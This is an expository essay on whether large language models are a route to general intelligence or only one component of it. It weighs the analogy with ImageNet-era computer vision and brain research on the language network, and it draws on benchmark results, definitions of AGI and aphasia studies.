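# Are large language models one component of intelligence or a route to general intelligence? The dispute and the computer-vision analogy

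## What the dispute is about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns from text by predicting what comes next. Systems built on LLMs now hold conversations, write software, operate computers and prove theorems. Some researchers think LLMs have mastered one faculty, language, much as earlier neural networks mastered image recognition, and that general intelligence needs something else. Others think that learning to predict text, followed by practice at solving problems, produces general reasoning, and that developers can add whatever is still missing. Both sides use "general intelligence" to mean, roughly, the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level. A machine with this ability is usually called an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

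The dispute intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Ben Goertzel, who was working on AGI when most of the field thought the idea cranky, was less impressed. He could do everything Astra did by himself, only more slowly, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

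### How developers build a current system

An LLM first cuts text into tokens, short strings of characters that need not mean anything by themselves. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token has a number, which the network turns into a vector, a list of values that training can adjust. The Transformer, the network design behind modern LLMs, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which each token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

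Pretraining is the first and largest stage. It adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over a huge body of text, where p is the probability the network assigns to token xₜ given the tokens before it. The right answer is already in the text, so developers can use vast collections from the internet without labelling them. Earlier language systems mostly learned one job, such as translation, from examples that people had labelled by hand. The argument about generality starts from the surprising finding that pretrained networks could do many jobs that nobody had trained them for.

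A pretrained network only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on the judgments of human raters, to make the kind of answer people prefer more likely. They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as code that has to pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Models trained this way write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview of the field in the news outlet Transformer, credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, though most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining.

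Images are also turned into tokens, so that one network can process both text and pictures. The software around the network provides the tools. When the model writes a request to search the web or run a program, the software carries it out and feeds the result back in as more text. Running this in a loop for hours produces an agent. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the product of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work (training a model to behave as its developers intend), and prominently features computer use and browsing. The numbers inside the network usually stay fixed once training ends, so whatever an agent learns during a task has to be in its input text or in files it can reopen.

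### Three claims that people run together

The most dismissive claim, the output-channel view, is that an LLM only produces language and does none of the thinking that the language expresses. People imply this more often than they state it, but the commentator Brock (2025) states it outright in *LLMs Are Universal Translators, Not Universal Thinkers*. If it were true, an LLM would do well wherever somebody had already done the thinking and written it down, but would fail on new problems unless some other system solved them. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which is difficult to reconcile with the view in its unqualified form. A defender can reply that a calculator or a proof checker helped, but a checker only accepts or rejects a proof that something else has to come up with.

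On the component view, LLMs supply one real part of intelligence, and systems of a different kind must supply the others. The Stanford computer scientist Chang (2026) holds a version of this view in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*. So does Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who wants to join language models to symbolic procedures. If the view is right, bigger networks and further training will improve some abilities only a little, while adding a different kind of system will improve them a lot. The view becomes less plausible whenever more training gives the same network an ability it was supposed to lack. This test works only if proponents name the missing part beforehand, since otherwise they can respond to each success by saying that the missing part is something else. Chang identifies it as a coordination layer that would recruit the relevant patterns,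 check whether the reasoning supports the answer, keep a record of commitments, and decide when to assert, revise or refuse.

According to the route view, developers can reach general intelligence by extending LLMs without replacing their core. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds a strong form of this view, as do Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who think, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that LLMs have already reached general intelligence. If the view is right, gaps in LLMs' abilities should shrink from one generation of models to the next as developers add data, practice problems, memory and tools. A gap that stayed open through several generations of serious effort would count against the view, especially if a system with no LLM at its centre then closed it. But a holder of the view can explain away such evidence by calling almost any addition an extension. Chang's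 layer shows how hard it is to tell an extension from a break with the route view. Chang maintains that LLMs alone are insufficient for AGI and also that the path to AGI runs through them, and much of the layer consists of several LLMs debating and auditing one another, with a memory attached. An engineer might describe the same thing as agent software and consider it consistent with the route view.

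Each claim needs its own evidence. An experiment showing that an LLM reasons would refute the output-channel view but not the component view, because a part that reasons can still be only a part. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, said before leaving the company that human-level AI would not come "just by scaling LLMs". Taken literally, this is compatible with a version of the route view that also relies on reinforcement learning and tools, although LeCun's own position goes further and calls for a different design. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, which fits either the component view or the route view until someone specifies the ideas.

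The route view also does not claim that LLMs are the only way to general intelligence, or the best one. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement-learning research, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company that plans to build systems that learn from their own experience, with no human data to imitate. His success would not refute the view that LLMs will reach general intelligence too.

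### What counts as an LLM

In September 2026, researchers debated the remark "what we have now are not LLMs". Companies and critics use the term every day, but it has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, a large language model is a network trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning takes a model outside that definition because it rewards text for being correct, whether or not anyone would have been likely to write it. In the loose sense, an LLM is any system with such a network at its core, which includes Astra.

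Chang favors the loose use of the name, arguing that instruction tuning, chains of thought and reinforcement learning all reshape the patterns in the network, but the result is still fast pattern completion that imitates deliberation. Someone who thinks that rewarding right answers teaches a new skill will naturally want a new name. The dispute about the name therefore depends partly on a factual question, which is how much models gain from reasoning training.

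Suppose a critic says that predicting text will never produce a system that reliably proves theorems, and a defender answers that current systems already prove them. The critic means the network straight after pretraining, while the defender means the same network after long further training on problems with checkable answers, running inside software that lets it test a proof and try again. Both can be right, unless the critic also claims that nothing built on text prediction can prove theorems, or the defender claims that pretraining alone produced this ability.

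The surrounding software can make an enormous difference by itself. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so that it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* come from two set-ups. With the standard software, which treats every company's model alike, Astra's best score was 62.7%. With software that carried Astra's reasoning over from one request to the next, the best score was 99.9%. The gap was widest when Astra ran at its "low" reasoning setting:

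| Reasoning setting | Standard software | Software that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model was the same in both columns, so whether the LLM can solve these games depends on the set-up. The better set-up added only Astra's own earlier reasoning, not a separate problem-solver. This slightly favours the route view, although Chang could fairly reply that keeping a record between steps is one of the missing layer's functions.

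Outsiders often cannot tell whether a result shows what a language model can do alone or what a larger system can do. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with the proof-checking program Lean confirming it afterwards, or whether the process had been iterative. The theorems are true either way, but the answer affects what deserves the credit and how far to expect the same ability in fields that have no automatic checker. A related confusion arose in September over OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra then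 formalised and checked it. As the AGI Society observed, what several systems can do together is not evidence of what Astra can do.

### Which tasks count as general intelligence

In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson said that current systems beat most people on most problems solvable on paper. LeCun replied to Wilson, and their positions differ over the qualifier "on paper". Some months earlier LeCun had co-written *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which criticizes several definitions of AGI. One is Hassabis's, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The paper objects that the word "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks such as moving about. Wilson's statement can likewise be true without covering most of a plumber's work.

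Other definitions set different requirements. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It tests ten abilities worth 10% each, including reasoning, memory and vision, and a system counts as AGI at 100%. It deliberately leaves out motor skill and touch. If physical skill were added as an eleventh ability of equal weight, a system with full marks on the original ten and none on the new one would drop to 91% and no longer count as AGI, even though the system itself had not changed.

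OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is not limited to cognitive work, so jobs such as nursing and construction count, and whether language models could meet it depends on how much of the economy those jobs make up. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a coffee test, which a system without a body cannot attempt because it requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

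Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. That is reasonable up to a point, since a person who loses the use of their limbs does not become less intelligent. But the coffee test is hard mostly because the machine has to infer where a stranger keeps the filters, detect that the jug is cracked, and change its plan. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find effortless, such as walking, are hard for computers, while chess is comparatively easy. If this is right, a definition that excludes physical tasks also excludes some difficult thinking.

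The evidence that Chen and colleagues cite fits the narrower definition. According to Johnson's summary for UC San Diego, they look for performance at increasingly demanding tiers. The lowest tier is conversation and basic literacy. The next requires gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and frontier LLMs meet both. A person could do almost all of this at a desk. LeCun and his co-authors cite the same article as an example of the belief that language is enough, which they consider mistaken.

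LeCun's paper also separates definitions based on what a system can already do from those based on how well it can learn something new, and it prefers the latter. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the second kind, since every game is unfamiliar. Yet Astra's near-perfect score did not settle the dispute. ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh told the Australian publication Information Age that the test covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of what AGI means.

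The definition of AGI matters more for deciding whether it has arrived than for deciding whether LLMs lead to it. Someone can agree with LeCun that AGI requires physical competence and still expect an LLM to acquire it once engineers connect it to cameras and motors. Someone else can accept the paper-only standard and think that LLMs can't meet it for reasons unrelated to bodies. For example, GPT-5 scored 57% overall in the 2025 evaluation by Hendrycks and colleagues, but zero on storing new long-term memories.

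## The analogy with computer vision

People who doubt that LLMs lead to general intelligence often compare them with image recognition. During the 2010s, neural networks went from clumsy to apparently human-level at naming the objects in photographs. Some observers expected much more to follow, but the networks just went on naming objects. Written out as an argument, the comparison runs:

1. Machines reached human-level scores in image recognition.
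2. Image recognition turned out to be one perceptual faculty, and it did not grow into general intelligence.
3. Language is likewise one faculty.
4. So success in language is no sign of general intelligence.

The full chain appears mainly in informal online discussion, while published authors tend to defend one or two links of it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, comes closest to defending all of it. He complains that people mistake performance for competence. If someone tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. Brooks (2017) pointed out that the image-labelling systems of the day could produce the same caption but had no chance of answering such questions. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates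 Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, had already made the point with a picture of a baby and a stuffed toy. Software that labelled the picture correctly would have been useless to a robot that had to pick up the baby. In an interview excerpted in Eponymous Pickle's *Rodney Brooks Talks about AI* (2023), he used the Frisbee example again to explain why GPT-4 did not put AGI within reach.

In November 2012, soon after image recognition began to work, Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was only part of the challenge of building intelligent machines. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, argued that other techniques would have to supplement it. Later that year, in the Nautilus article *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, he called deep learning "a tool for perceptual classification, when general intelligence involves so much more". Musser (2024), in *Building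 Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, supported the third premise, describing language as the one piece of AGI that LLMs have unequivocally solved.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. The history of image recognition can show that a human-level score does not guarantee general intelligence. But a score can be a sign of general intelligence without guaranteeing it, just as a cough is a sign of pneumonia even though most coughs come from colds. To show that success in language is no sign at all, a critic also has to show that whatever kept image recognition narrow keeps language models narrow too.

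### How machines caught up with people on ImageNet

ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began assembling in the late 2000s. From 2010, an annual contest used a part of it covering 1,000 categories, including school buses and more than a hundred breeds of dog. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled pictures and tested them on new ones. Programs were usually scored by top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses.

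Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 contest with the network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most rivals had hand-designed the visual features their programs looked for, such as particular arrangements of edges. The winning network, later called AlexNet, learned its features from the pixels. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, and training took five or six days on two graphics cards meant for video games.

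Contestants then made their networks deeper, until extra layers began to reduce accuracy. He, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), found that a 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one even on the pictures it had trained on. They had each block of layers compute a correction F(x) to its input x and pass on x + F(x), instead of F(x) alone as in an ordinary network. A block that can't improve its input can then easily learn to keep F(x) near zero, which leaves the input almost unchanged. This design, called ResNet, let them train a network with 152 layers, and a combination of several ResNets won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

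This looked superhuman because of a comparison in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015). The well-known human benchmark came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong by the same measure. A second person, who had practised less, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. About a quarter of Karpathy's mistakes came from not realising that a category existed, and over a third came from fine distinctions, such as those between similar breeds of dog.

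Later comparisons were more favorable to people. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people for the task and found them about four percentage points more accurate than the best model on the 590 categories of inanimate objects. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, puts human accuracy at 99% and the best model's at 95%.

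ImageNet's labels also have problems. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had annotators relabel 31,250 of its evaluation pictures. About 38% showed objects from more than one category, although the original labelling allowed only one label per picture, and about 4% showed nothing from any category. So the first premise is true by the contest's own measure, but it is much less clear that it is true of recognising objects in general, let alone of seeing.

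### What the high scores hid

A network can get the right answer for a bad reason. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that sorted photos of skin lesions into benign and malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the photo included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in photos of malignant lesions and not in the others.

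Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues looked for a more general shortcut in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin, and asked people and networks to pick one of 16 categories. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape 96% of the time. A standard ResNet did so only 22% of the time and otherwise went by texture, which in this example means answering "elephant". The network could usually recognize cats in ImageNet by their fur, so it had little need to learn their outline.

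*ObjectNet* tests a different weakness, the recognition of objects in unusual poses and places. Photos on the web tend to show chairs upright and pans in kitchens. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes under instructions that varied the room, the object's rotation and the camera angle, so that a chair might be lying on its back in a bathroom. The dataset has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the overlapping categories, leading networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. Borji later recovered part of the loss by cropping the pictures to the object, so some of the difficulty came from cluttered rooms rather than odd poses.

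In 2019 Recht and colleagues at Berkeley built a new test set of ordinary photos by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and networks were 11 to 14 points less accurate on it. Karlsson presents this as a failure to replicate the finding that machines outperform people. But the networks that did best on the old photos also did best on the new ones, so a decade of rising scores reflected real progress, though less than the scores indicated.

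These findings weaken the analogy in one way. If the networks of 2015 never mastered seeing, we can't learn from their history what happens once a machine masters a faculty. A sceptic can answer that LLMs' high scores on reasoning tests may also conceal shortcuts. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. This is a good reason to test LLMs on new and altered problems, but it doesn't show how well they will do.

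Much of the vision networks' weakness came from the training that researchers had chosen, and they could remove that part without giving up neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues retrained the same ResNet design on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The network then classified images by shape 81% of the time. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with their captions (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). It scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, while a ResNet with the same accuracy on ImageNet scored 32.6%.

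### One school bus, two kinds of model

Suppose an ImageNet classifier receives a photo of a school bus. The input is a fixed grid, typically 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The output is 1,000 probabilities that add up to one, perhaps 0.93 for "school bus", 0.04 for "minibus" and 0.03 spread across the other 998 labels. A user can't ask the classifier how many children fit on the bus, because it accepts only pixels and has no label for the answer. If the bus is lying on its side, the top label may be "snowplow", as in an experiment that Marcus recounts in Nautilus.

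A language model takes any text that fits within its length limit. The software picks a next token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, which produces an answer of whatever length is needed. Many different jobs then have the same form:

| Job | Text the model receives | A good continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | "The school bus is late" in French is | "Le bus scolaire est en retard" |
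| Arithmetic | A bus seats 48 and 130 children are going. Buses needed: | 3 |
| Proof step | n is even, so n = 2k for some whole number k. Hence n² = | 4k², which is also even |
| Plan | The bus has broken down on a motorway. First, | get the children out on the side away from traffic |

The two outputs differ in how much information they can carry. A choice among 1,000 labels carries at most about 10 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible 100-token answers, or roughly 10⁴⁷⁰, so one answer can carry up to about 1,560 bits.

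This difference shows that a language model's format does not confine it to one job. Developers can train and test the same network on both translation and proofs without rebuilding it. The image classifier was narrow partly because of its format, so a critic can't assume that a language model is narrow just because the classifier was. *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly describes LLMs as more general than programs trained to predict house prices or play chess, but far less general than people.

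But an interface doesn't guarantee good output. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated sentences from the frequencies with which one English word follows another. Like a language model, a table of such frequencies gives probabilities for the next word after any text, but it couldn't organise a school trip. A task with a narrow interface can also be hard. If someone photographed an exam question with a thousand options and made each option a label, an image classifier would have to solve the problem to get the label right.

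A modern LLM differs from Shannon's table in how often its continuations are correct, and Brooks's own example works against the analogy. Any current chatbot can say what shape a Frisbee is, whether a three-month-old can play with one and whether you should eat it, the questions Brooks used to show how little image-labeling systems understood about the things they labeled correctly. By 2023 he was citing other failures. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, he quoted an exchange in which ChatGPT concluded that a table had failed to fit in a car because the table was too small, and he wrote that such a system "cannot reason, and it has no model of the world".

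The claim that systems built on LLMs can't reason now looks wrong as a general statement, given Astra's results on unfamiliar games and the new theorems that AI systems have proved. But Brooks is still right to warn, more narrowly, that when a machine does one thing well, you can't infer that it does related things well in the way you could with a person.

A language model can also do the classifier's job, but GPT-4o did it less accurately than the best specialized network. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts pictures, the names of all 1,000 ImageNet categories and asked it to choose one for each photo. About 5% of its answers were not on the list. After the researchers matched these to the closest label, its accuracy on their corrected answer key was 82.4%, against 90.0% for the best network trained specifically on ImageNet. When GPT-4o named the object without the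 list and software matched its answer to a category, its accuracy was 77.6%.

The specialist was therefore more accurate on the task it was trained for, although the original, faulty labels had made its lead look almost twice as large. On pictures of a single object where the new annotators had rejected the old label, GPT-4o scored 38.3% and the specialist 26.8%. The specialist had probably learned the original labellers' habits as well as what the objects look like. GPT-4o's breadth made it somewhat less accurate overall, but also less dependent on the quirks of one dataset.

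### What image recognition led to

The second premise combines a claim about image classifiers with a claim about the research that produced them. The first claim is correct, since no one produced a general reasoner by making AlexNet or ResNet larger. The second is wrong, because much of that research was later used in LLMs.

The clearest thing LLMs inherited from computer vision is ResNet's residual connection. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer with a connection of the form x + F(x) around each of its main components, and today's LLMs still use such connections. AlexNet also persuaded researchers that large networks trained on graphics processors could beat carefully engineered rivals. The processors that now train LLMs descend from those gaming cards. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, later co-founded OpenAI.

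Pretraining also spread partly from computer vision to language. Vision researchers had found that a network trained on ImageNet was a good starting point for other visual tasks, even ones with few labelled examples. Howard and Ruder applied this approach to language in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018). They pretrained a network to predict text, then adapted it to sort documents into categories. On one task, with 100 labelled examples, it matched a network trained from scratch on a hundred times as many.

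In *Visualizing the deep learning revolution*, Ngo says that researchers in vision, games, language and science have made most of their progress by scaling up a handful of relatively simple algorithms. If so, image recognition was an early product of a general method, and treating it as a separate technology that ran its course is misleading.

LLMs also drew on work outside computer vision. The attention mechanism, which a Transformer uses to move information between tokens, came from machine translation, and next-word prediction predates both AlexNet and attention. The history also supports the route view less than it first appears to, because researchers replaced the photographs, the labels and the basic layer design between AlexNet and GPT. If LLMs relate to general intelligence as AlexNet relates to LLMs, then today's work is useful progress towards a system with a different core, which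 is close to what moderate holders of the component view expect.

### Whether language is one faculty in the same sense

The third premise depends on an ambiguity in the word "language". The word can mean the ability to form and understand sentences, which Musser's article calls formal competence. Nancy Kanwisher, an MIT neuroscientist, uses it this way when she tells Musser that LLMs are "language processors" and that we shouldn't expect them to think. But "language" can also mean everything people have written down. LLMs learn from what people have written, but that doesn't mean they learn only how to form and understand sentences.

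A photo records the light that reached a camera, and an ImageNet label names one kind of object in it. The written record of a bus crash might include witness statements, a calculation of the braking distance, a dispute over who was to blame and a plan to fix the junction. The people who wrote these had to use sight, memory, arithmetic and social judgment. A network trained to predict the text improves by learning any regularity that helps, whichever of these abilities produced it.

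Still, the text contains the results of thinking but often leaves out the steps, so a network may learn to predict the results in some other way. A driver's feel for the brake pedal hardly appears in the text at all.

The training method makes at least as much difference as the subject matter. In one pass through its training pictures, AlexNet had about 1.2 million human-supplied labels to learn from. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could learn from about 300 billion tokens because its pretraining was self-supervised, meaning it needed no human labels. Training on a fixed set of labels rewards a network only for telling the categories apart, so once fur is enough to identify a cat, there is little pressure to learn more about cats.

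For years, programs learned from labelled text to sort film reviews into positive and negative or emails into spam and not spam, and they were as narrow as any image classifier. The analogy's contrast between vision and language is therefore partly a contrast between training with fixed labels and training without them. Researchers have since trained vision models without fixed labels too, including on video, and those models are less narrow.

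Some vision researchers accepted that language research was ahead of theirs and tried to explain why. In *Towards AGI in Computer Vision*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) observed that chat systems had brought a wide range of language tasks into one model, while vision still had nothing comparable. They thought the reason was that vision systems had no way to learn from an environment, something language research had, in their view, already achieved "in the text world". This is odd support for the third premise, because if they are right, language and vision differed in the respect that mattered for generality. A sceptic can accept their diagnosis and reply that a world made of text is a poor substitute for the physical one.

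Even if language is only one component of intelligence, it may have an unusual role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models (2024)* describes two ways to extend an LLM: modify the network to accept other kinds of input, or combine it with separate networks and conventional programs. In the second arrangement, the parts can exchange information in ordinary language, which serves as a "universal API", a common interface through which different programs communicate. An image classifier, with its thousand labels, could never have played this role. Such a system would be consistent with the component view, since it has several parts. But the LLM would connect the other parts, which the comparison with image recognition gives no reason to expect.

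Marcus's old predictions are a more direct test, because he named the missing abilities in advance. In 2012 he listed causal relationships, abstract ideas such as "sibling", logical inference and knowledge of what objects are for. In 2018 he added that deep learning had no obvious way to absorb basic facts, such as that dogs have noses, and that anyone hoping to build machines that learn by reading Wikipedia should consider starting with symbols. LLMs have since learned a vast number of such facts by reading, and they now handle much of the rest of his list. So neural networks could learn more than perceptual classification, which is where he had drawn the limit.

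He can point out, with some justification, that the strongest systems also run code and use proof checkers, which manipulate symbols as he recommended. This supports his case for hybrid systems more than it supports the analogy, because the network still has to write the code and find the proof.

Sceptics can also appeal to AI's whole record instead of computer vision. *AGI Progress Report* notes that IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo both led people to overestimate the technology. Brooks lists some thirty techniques that people took as heralds of human-level intelligence, from the search algorithms of the 1960s through deep learning to LLMs. He acknowledges the weakness of this reasoning. He was right to discount all the earlier waves of excitement, but he wonders whether he is now "just pattern matching", and says time will tell. Most of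 the programs on his list did one kind of task, so their record is a weaker guide to a system that can translate, program and prove theorems with the same network.

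## Whether language is a separate module in the brain

The best evidence that language is one faculty among several comes from the human brain. Musser supports Kanwisher's remark that LLMs are "language processors" by noting that after a stroke in one of the brain's language areas, people may be unable to speak but still add numbers, play chess and compose symphonies as well as before. If thinking can survive the loss of language, a machine might be excellent at language without being able to think.

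Researchers have made a strong case that adults can reason without using language. It is much less clear what this implies about a machine that learns from language.

### How researchers find the language network

Evelina Fedorenko, also at MIT, has spent some 15 years studying what she calls the language network. In most people it consists of three areas on the side of the left frontal lobe and a couple more along the temporal lobe. Her lab has scanned about 1,400 people. Clumped together, the network would be about the size of a strawberry, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*. The network's position varies between people, so averaging many people's scans blurs it into neighbouring areas that do other jobs. Researchers therefore find it separately in each person, with a short task called a localizer.

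To find a person's language network, researchers use an fMRI scanner to track blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are more active, while the person reads sentences and, at other times, lists of nonwords. Both conditions involve looking at strings of letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The areas that respond clearly more to the sentences are that person's language network. Researchers can then test whether those areas respond when the same person does sums.

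The brain's language areas respond to speech, writing and sign language, but not to arithmetic or music. They respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's famous example of grammatical nonsense, as to sentences that could be true. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko told Quanta Magazine that this network is "basically a glorified parser" and that thinking happens outside it. She had originally expected parts of it to handle every kind of hierarchical structure, including mathematics and music. Asked whether she meant that everyone has an LLM in their head, she answered "Pretty much", though she was comparing the network to early LLMs.

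Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that some critics think the view of language as a separate module relies too heavily on fMRI, while others doubt that anyone can separate the form of language from its use.

### Reasoning with the language network idle or damaged

Logic is a hard test for Fedorenko's view, because a logical argument is built from parts much as a sentence is. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned 29 healthy adults, who each did the localizer and at least one of three reasoning tasks.

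In the first task, 17 people saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to work out the rule. After eight problems, the researchers showed them the rule and had them apply it to two more lists. Comparing the two stages let the researchers separate discovering a rule from applying it.

In the second, 23 people judged syllogisms. In an easy one, the premises are that if the block is large, it is not yellow, and that the block is large. The conclusion is that it is not yellow. In a hard one, the second premise is that the block is yellow, and the conclusion is that it is not large. The hard problem uses nearly the same words, but the deduction takes more effort. Half the problems used made-up words, as in "If the tep is ag".

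In the third, 17 people looked at four geometric patterns and picked the one that broke the rule. In the easy version, they could spot it at a glance.

| Task | Comparison | Language network | Areas that responded more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Finding a rule v. applying it | Small increase | Multiple demand network |
| Syllogisms | Hard v. easy | No reliable increase | Other frontal and parietal areas |
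| Patterns | Hard v. easy | No reliable increase | Multiple demand network |

The multiple demand network is a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Damage to it lowers fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The language network's response when people had to find rules was less than a quarter of the difference between its responses to sentences and nonwords. It was as active during syllogisms as during ordinary reading, as expected because people had to read them, but harder deductions did not increase its activity.

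The brain does not seem to have a single reasoning module that an LLM might lack. Syllogisms and number rules engaged different areas, and earlier studies had found other areas for reasoning about people and about physical objects.

A scan can't show whether the language network is necessary, so the researchers also tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, had large lesions in the left frontal and temporal areas. Both had great trouble with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", where only grammar shows who splashed whom. Yet S.A. worked out 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from healthy people of similar age. On a standard pattern-completion test they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. They could also explain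 the rules with gestures or a sketch, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

Two patients are enough to show that reasoning without the language network is possible. Such severe aphasia is rare, and milder cases would be weaker evidence because the patient might be reasoning with what remained of the network. A more serious limitation is that the patients could not attempt the syllogisms, which are verbal. The pattern test involves guessing rules as well as deduction, so only the scans provide evidence on pure deduction.

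Kean and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not address how language might help people acquire logical concepts or learn to reason as children. This is the study's most important limit for the dispute about LLMs. Both patients had grown up speaking English, so they may have learned to reason partly through language and kept that ability after losing the language.

### Knowing a language and using it

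In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, including Kanwisher and Fedorenko, use the brain research to divide linguistic ability into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, such as writing "the keys on the cabinet are" instead of "is". In people, the language network handles this. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. On their account, LLMs had largely mastered formal competence but were much less reliable at functional competence.

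Researchers can use the vectors inside an LLM to predict how strongly a person's language network will respond to a sentence the person has never seen. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Language to Cognition* that formal competence models this network better than functional competence does, and in their subtitle they describe LLMs as outgrowing the network.

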